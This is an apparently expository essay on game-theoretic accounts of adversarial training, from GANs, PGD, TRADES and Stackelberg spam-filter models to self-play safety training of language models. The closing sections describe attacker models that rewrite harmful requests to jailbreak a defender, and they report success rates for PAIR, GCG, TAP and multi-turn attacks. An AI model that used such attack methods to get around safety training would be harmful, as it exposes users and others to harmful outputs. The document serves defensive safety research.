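Schäfer and colleagues' simplest example challenges the equilibrium account less than it appears to. In the game f = x² + 10xy + y², the origin is the worst choice for the maximising player, y, when x = 0, yet both players converge to it with learning rates of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y. But like the origin of the earlier game f = 3x² + 4xy + y², it is an equilibrium if y moves first, and the players converge to it because y, the nominal follower, learns too slowly. This explanation can fail with more variables, because a stable point need not then be an equilibrium under either order of play.

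The MNIST experiment is better evidence, because the GAN produced good images while its discriminator was not at a local optimum. However, that GAN would have diverged if training had continued long enough, so the networks had not settled anywhere. The equilibrium theory does not predict that they would settle. Mescheder and colleagues had already shown that unregularised GANs can fail to converge even when they start close to the solution. The experiment therefore shows that a GAN can produce good images before it reaches an equilibrium, or without ever reaching one, but not where a regularised GAN ends up after long training.

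The success of competitive gradient descent also has more than one explanation. Each player's update accounts for the other's next step, which reduces cycling, so the method should help whether or not the equilibrium explains the quality of the images. Schäfer and colleagues also see a possible link between their account and proximal equilibria, in which a penalty limits the discriminator's response. In both accounts, a generator can be stable even though an unrestricted discriminator would eventually defeat it.

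The results from 2025 fit both accounts. R3GAN trained stably for a long time, while Lin and colleagues kept an early version of their one-step image generator. Both groups judged their models mainly by sample quality.

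## Does the same reasoning apply to adversarial training of classifiers and language models?

In adversarial training, the developer moves first by choosing the weights θ. For each image s with correct label c, the attacker then chooses the change δ in the set S that maximizes the loss L(θ, s + δ, c). Developers can usually only approximate this best reply, and the attacker's goal may not be the exact opposite of the developer's.

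### Differentiating at the attack

In each training step, the developer first searches for a strong attack with projected gradient ascent (PGD), which takes several steps up the slope of the loss in δ and moves δ back into S whenever it leaves. The developer then takes a gradient step in θ, treating the attack as fixed.

Treating the attack as fixed is correct if the search has found the best attack and no other attack does equally well. The best attack often lies at the edge of S, where the loss's slope in δ is not zero, but the envelope argument still works because S does not depend on θ. When θ changes slightly, the best attack can only slide along the edge, and this movement does not change the loss to first order.

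Mądry and colleagues made a broader claim, which they presented as a corollary of Danskin's theorem. They stated that the gradient at any best attack gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023) refuted this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The claim can fail when several attacks tie. Suppose the classifier has two weights, and two attacks on an image give the losses

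L₁ = 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and L₂ = 1 - θ₁ + θ₂.

At θ = (0, 0), both losses are 1. The gradient of L₁ is (2, 1), so a gradient descent step on L₁ with step size t moves θ to (-2t, -t). L₁ falls to 1 - 5t, but L₂ rises to 1 + t, so the worst-case loss increases however small the step is. Lowering only θ₂ by t would reduce both losses to 1 - t. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem with steps of ordinary size.

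Latorre and colleagues proposed using several attacks at once to estimate the direction in which the worst-case loss falls fastest. In the example, this is the direction that changes only θ₂. On CIFAR10, their method made classifiers robust faster than PGD did early in training, and was more stable. But PGD worked better for networks that combine two common components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) discusses how to adapt the method to text.

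An incomplete search causes a different problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading if the attack is far from the best one, and notes that people usually stop the search early. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that such an attack is still the best one within some smaller set, so a small enough training step lowers the loss at that attack. But the same step can make an attack elsewhere in S stronger.

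### Training against a known attack algorithm

The developer can instead account for the search that the attacker actually runs. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, write the attack as A(θ), the output of a fixed algorithm that starts afresh each time. The developer then minimises f(θ, A(θ)), whose gradient is

f_θ + (dA/dθ)ᵀ f_δ.

Standard adversarial training uses only the first term. The second term matters when the follower's search stops early, as does its counterpart in unrolled GANs. Unlike the follower in adversarial training, a GAN's discriminator continues from its current weights instead of starting again.

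This turns the game into a minimisation problem. If the attack changes smoothly with θ, stochastic gradient descent cannot get stuck in a cycle, and it finds an approximate stationary point using a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/ε⁴. The guarantee also covers an attacker who runs several such algorithms and keeps the best output. In the worst case, the constants in the bound grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, although the gradients did not grow this way in the experiments.

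The theory does not cover PGD, because projecting δ back into S can make the attack change abruptly. Fiez and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on MNIST against ten steps of gradient ascent without projection, so only the number and size of the steps limited δ. The full gradient made the classifier more robust than the first term alone, and both did much better than training without attacks. However, the guarantee applies only to the attack algorithms in the training objective, so a different attack might still succeed.

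### Why attacker and defender may need different objectives

Robust training is meant to prevent classification errors. The error on an image is 1 if the classifier chooses the wrong class and 0 otherwise. If the defender minimises this error and the attacker maximises it, the game is zero-sum. However, the error has no useful gradient because it is constant except where it jumps between 0 and 1.

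Developers therefore replace it with a smooth substitute, or surrogate. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. In base 2, this loss is never smaller than the error, because a classifier that chooses the wrong class gives the correct one a probability of at most 1/2.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution suits the defender but not the attacker. Lowering an upper bound on the error limits the error, but raising the bound need not cause one. Their example becomes concrete with ten classes and two possible attacks:

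| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Highest probability of a wrong class | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Classifier's answer | Correct | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy, base 2 | 3.18 | 1.03 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which does not fool the classifier, over B, which does. This mismatch can occur only with three or more classes. With two, any change that raises the loss also shifts probability to the one wrong class, so both objectives favour the same attack.

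Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means that the classifier is wrong, so if no change within S produces one, the attacker cannot fool the classifier. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is general-sum rather than zero-sum.

Their claim that using the same surrogate for both players "voids all guarantees" of robustness is too strong. The highest cross-entropy over S is still an upper bound on the worst-case error, so a classifier that brings this bound close to zero is robust. Their objective gives a tighter bound, 1.03 instead of 3.18 in the example. Both bounds require the attacker to solve its problem exactly, and a failed search does not prove that no successful attack exists.

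Because the game is now general-sum, the envelope argument no longer applies. The defender's full gradient should include the effect of its weights on the attack, but the algorithm as published updates the weights while holding the attack fixed.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. They used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. In each pair, the first number is for the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation data, and the second is for the last checkpoint. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

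| Training method | Unaltered images | Under 40-step PGD | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 45.9 / 39.5 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 / 81.4 | 47.8 / 42.9 | 43.3 / 41.3 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.2 / 45.0 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 49.2 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

The main benefit of BETA training is that it largely avoided robust overfitting, a problem with standard methods in which robustness on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. If training stops at the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA is about as robust as ten-step PGD, although it needs nine searches per image instead of one. BETA was more robust with twenty steps but took even more computation.

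BETA also works well for testing classifiers. On nine published robust models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that uses more steps and several restarts.

### Is TRADES zero-sum?

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a penalty to the loss on unaltered images. If p(s) stands for the classifier's predicted probabilities for an image s, the developer minimises the average of

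L(θ, s, c) + β max over δ in S of KL(p(s), p(s + δ)),

where KL measures how much the two predictions differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker maximises only the second term, so the objectives look different. But the first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker would make the same choice if it maximised the whole expression. TRADES is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, even when the developer moves first.

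The mismatch with classification error remains, and here it can occur with only two classes. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the original image. An attack that lowers this to 0.45 causes an error, and the KL term is about 0.05. An attack that raises it to 0.99 makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, but the KL term is about 1.18. An attacker who maximises the KL term would therefore choose the second attack, which causes no error.

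### An early general-sum model of spam filtering

Researchers used general-sum games for this kind of problem before adversarial training became common. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models an email provider that chooses a spam filter and senders who then adapt their messages. The provider wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate email, whereas a fraudster wants to profit from the messages that get through. These goals conflict but are not exact opposites, so a provider who assumes the worst case may be too pessimistic.

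In their model, each player has its own loss for each message. The provider's objective also penalizes large filter weights w, and the senders' objective penalizes changes to their messages in proportion to the square of the distance moved. If several replies are equally good for the senders, the provider assumes they will choose the one that is worst for it.

Brückner and Scheffer give conditions under which such ties don't matter. If the senders' loss is smooth and convex and they can reach any combination of the filter's features, each message has a single best altered feature vector. This vector equals the original plus a multiple of w, so the senders' problem reduces to one equation per message. A standard solver can then find a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the provider's problem, though not necessarily the global solution.

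A simple example shows why the provider of a spam filter should anticipate the sender's reply. Suppose a spam message has one feature with value 1, so a filter with weight w gives it a score of w. The sender minimises this score plus the squared change in the feature, and so lowers the feature by w/2. The score is then w - w²/2, which is 0.5 for a weight of 1, 0 for a weight of 2, and -1.5 for a weight of 3. The larger weights catch less spam here because the sender gains more from altering a feature with a larger weight. A provider who ignored the reply would expect them to catch more.

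*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the model requires the provider to know the sender's costs and options perfectly, and the sender to know the filter. Brückner and Scheffer had earlier studied simultaneous play in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, and continued this work with Kanzow in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012). They found conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium, but a provider who plays it has no guarantee if senders can probe the filter before writing their messages.

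Later work seeks faster ways to solve the leader-follower version. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) covers squared losses, and *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) aims for global solutions.

### Stackelberg regularisation for language tasks

In language processing, adversarial training can also improve performance on ordinary text. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses an objective much like that of TRADES. Since words are discrete, the attacker changes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. A strong attacker can make the model fit the original text less well, so the method limits the attacker to a few gradient steps.

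Their method, SALT, lets the model anticipate those steps by differentiating through them, which adds the same kind of gradient term as in unrolled GANs. Zuo and colleagues contrast this with the usual zero-sum formulation, but both players still use the same penalty. As in TRADES, the attacker would make the same choice if it maximised the model's whole loss. SALT does change the model's gradient, and this matters because the attacker stops before reaching its best reply.

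The table compares SALT with the same models trained without attacks and with SMART, an earlier adversarial regularisation method. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and Adversarial NLI contains questions that people wrote to fool language models.

| Test | No attacks | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese, BLEU | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
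| German to English, BLEU | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German, BLEU | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE development set, average | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial NLI development set | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The GLUE score was slightly higher than the 84.0 of a standard model about three times as large. One or two attack steps were enough. Zuo and colleagues suggest that unrolling works better here than in GANs because an embedding has far fewer dimensions than a discriminator has weights, so the gradients are less noisy.

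*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) applies the same idea to groups of agents that learn by trial and error. Ordinary adversarial regularisation made the agents' training unstable, but the Stackelberg version stabilised it.

### Self-play between language models

Recent work on chatbots trains an attacker that writes whole prompts. The aim is a model that refuses harmful requests, however an attacker words them, but still answers harmless ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat this as a zero-sum game. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both roles:

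1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
4. The defender gains reward for safe responses and for refusing only harmful prompts, and the attacker's reward is the opposite.

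Reinforcement learning then updates the shared model for both roles. Both players also earn a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the request's original intent.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of the game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. In this version, an unsafe response scores -1 and a safe one, including any refusal, scores at least 0. If some prompt led to an unsafe response, the attacker could use it every time and keep the defender's score at -1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would not be playing a best response.

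This proof leaves out the additional rewards. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximate constraints on what the players may do and state that the proof carries over unchanged. However, one of these constraints is that the defender must not refuse harmless prompts, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses every prompt. Replacing it with a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely repairs the argument, as long as the model can do this.

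Self-RedTeam made all five tested models safer. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that produced harmful responses fell from 13.1% to 6.4%. Training the same model against a fixed set of prompts reduced it to 8.4%. On adversarial prompts from another test, WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for the fixed set. The 14B model's general conversational ability improved slightly, but Llama-3.1-8B's declined.

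Training both roles also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its prompts, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% under self-play.

### A general-sum version

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker gains from any bad response, including nonsense. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request directly or deflects a harmless one. A nonsensical response is bad for the defender but doesn't reward the attacker, so the game is general-sum.

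The attacker and defender are separate models. A judge picks the better of two responses, because language models are better at such comparisons than at giving consistent scores. To make training more stable, both players generate text with a moving average of their recent weights. A penalty also keeps each player close to its original model, so the attacker's prompts stay readable.

Paulus and colleagues state that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium if the players can assign a separate probability to every possible text. The penalty makes each player's objective strongly concave in these probabilities. They reason that the defender has one best way to respond to each prompt, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker then has one best way to write prompts.

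This reasoning assumes that the prompt alone determines how good each response is. But the rewards also depend on the original request, which the defender does not see. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best response would depend on how often the attacker used it for each kind of request. Requiring prompts to keep the intent of the original request makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

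Paulus and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. PAIR and GCG adapt their prompts to the model under attack. Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed prompts | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
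| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered, % | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame did much better against most attacks, but not against GCG, which produces unreadable strings that training did not cover. After AdvGame training, Llama-3.1-8B also answered only 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam for the same comparison, and it answered 72.8%. Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6% for their version, so the result seems to depend strongly on the training run or the test method.

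The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the general-sum reward, because AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its separate models, judge and use of averaged weights. None of the ablations Paulus and colleagues describe changes only the attacker's reward. A variant that kept the general-sum reward and separate models, but trained on individual scores with another algorithm, had attack success rates of 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak. Removing only the averaging from AdvGame raised its rates to 19.9% and 49.5%. When the attacker learned only the required format, the rates were 5.1% and 16.6%, so training the attacker to do more than that helped, but the averaging mattered more.

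### Whether the guarantees reach the trained models

Neither equilibrium result guarantees that a trained language model is safe. Liu and colleagues describe what would be true at an equilibrium but do not prove that training reaches one, and gradient methods in general-sum games can fail to converge even near an equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues prove uniqueness only for players who can set every probability separately, whereas networks share weights across all their responses.

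The tests also show that the safety property in Liu and colleagues' theorem does not fully hold in practice. After self-play, PAIR still succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in 10.8% of cases. This test used a different judge from the one in training, and the theorem guarantees safety only as measured by the training judge. An equilibrium could therefore include harmful responses that the training judge does not flag. X-Teaming, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, succeeded in 66% of cases, but the theorem covers only single prompts.

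AdvGame's equilibrium implies that the attacker cannot improve on its own objective, though some responses may still be unsafe. The evidence on this is mixed. With ten attempts per request, the trained attacker succeeded against its own Qwen defender in 11.3% of cases, slightly more than PAIR and another readable attack, TAP. Against the Llama defender, TAP succeeded in 12.8% of cases and the trained attacker in 9.7%. These tests count only harmful responses, whereas the attacker's full objective also includes a penalty for departing from the original model.

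Even an exact Nash equilibrium might not be the best choice for a developer, who moves first by releasing the model. In the idealised zero-sum game, the order of play doesn't affect the value if players can choose any probabilities over a finite set of texts. But in a general-sum game, the developer might do better by committing to a defender that steers attackers towards less harmful prompts. To find such a defender, the developer would have to account for how the attacker adapts, whereas AdvGame updates the defender as if the attacker's current way of writing prompts were fixed.
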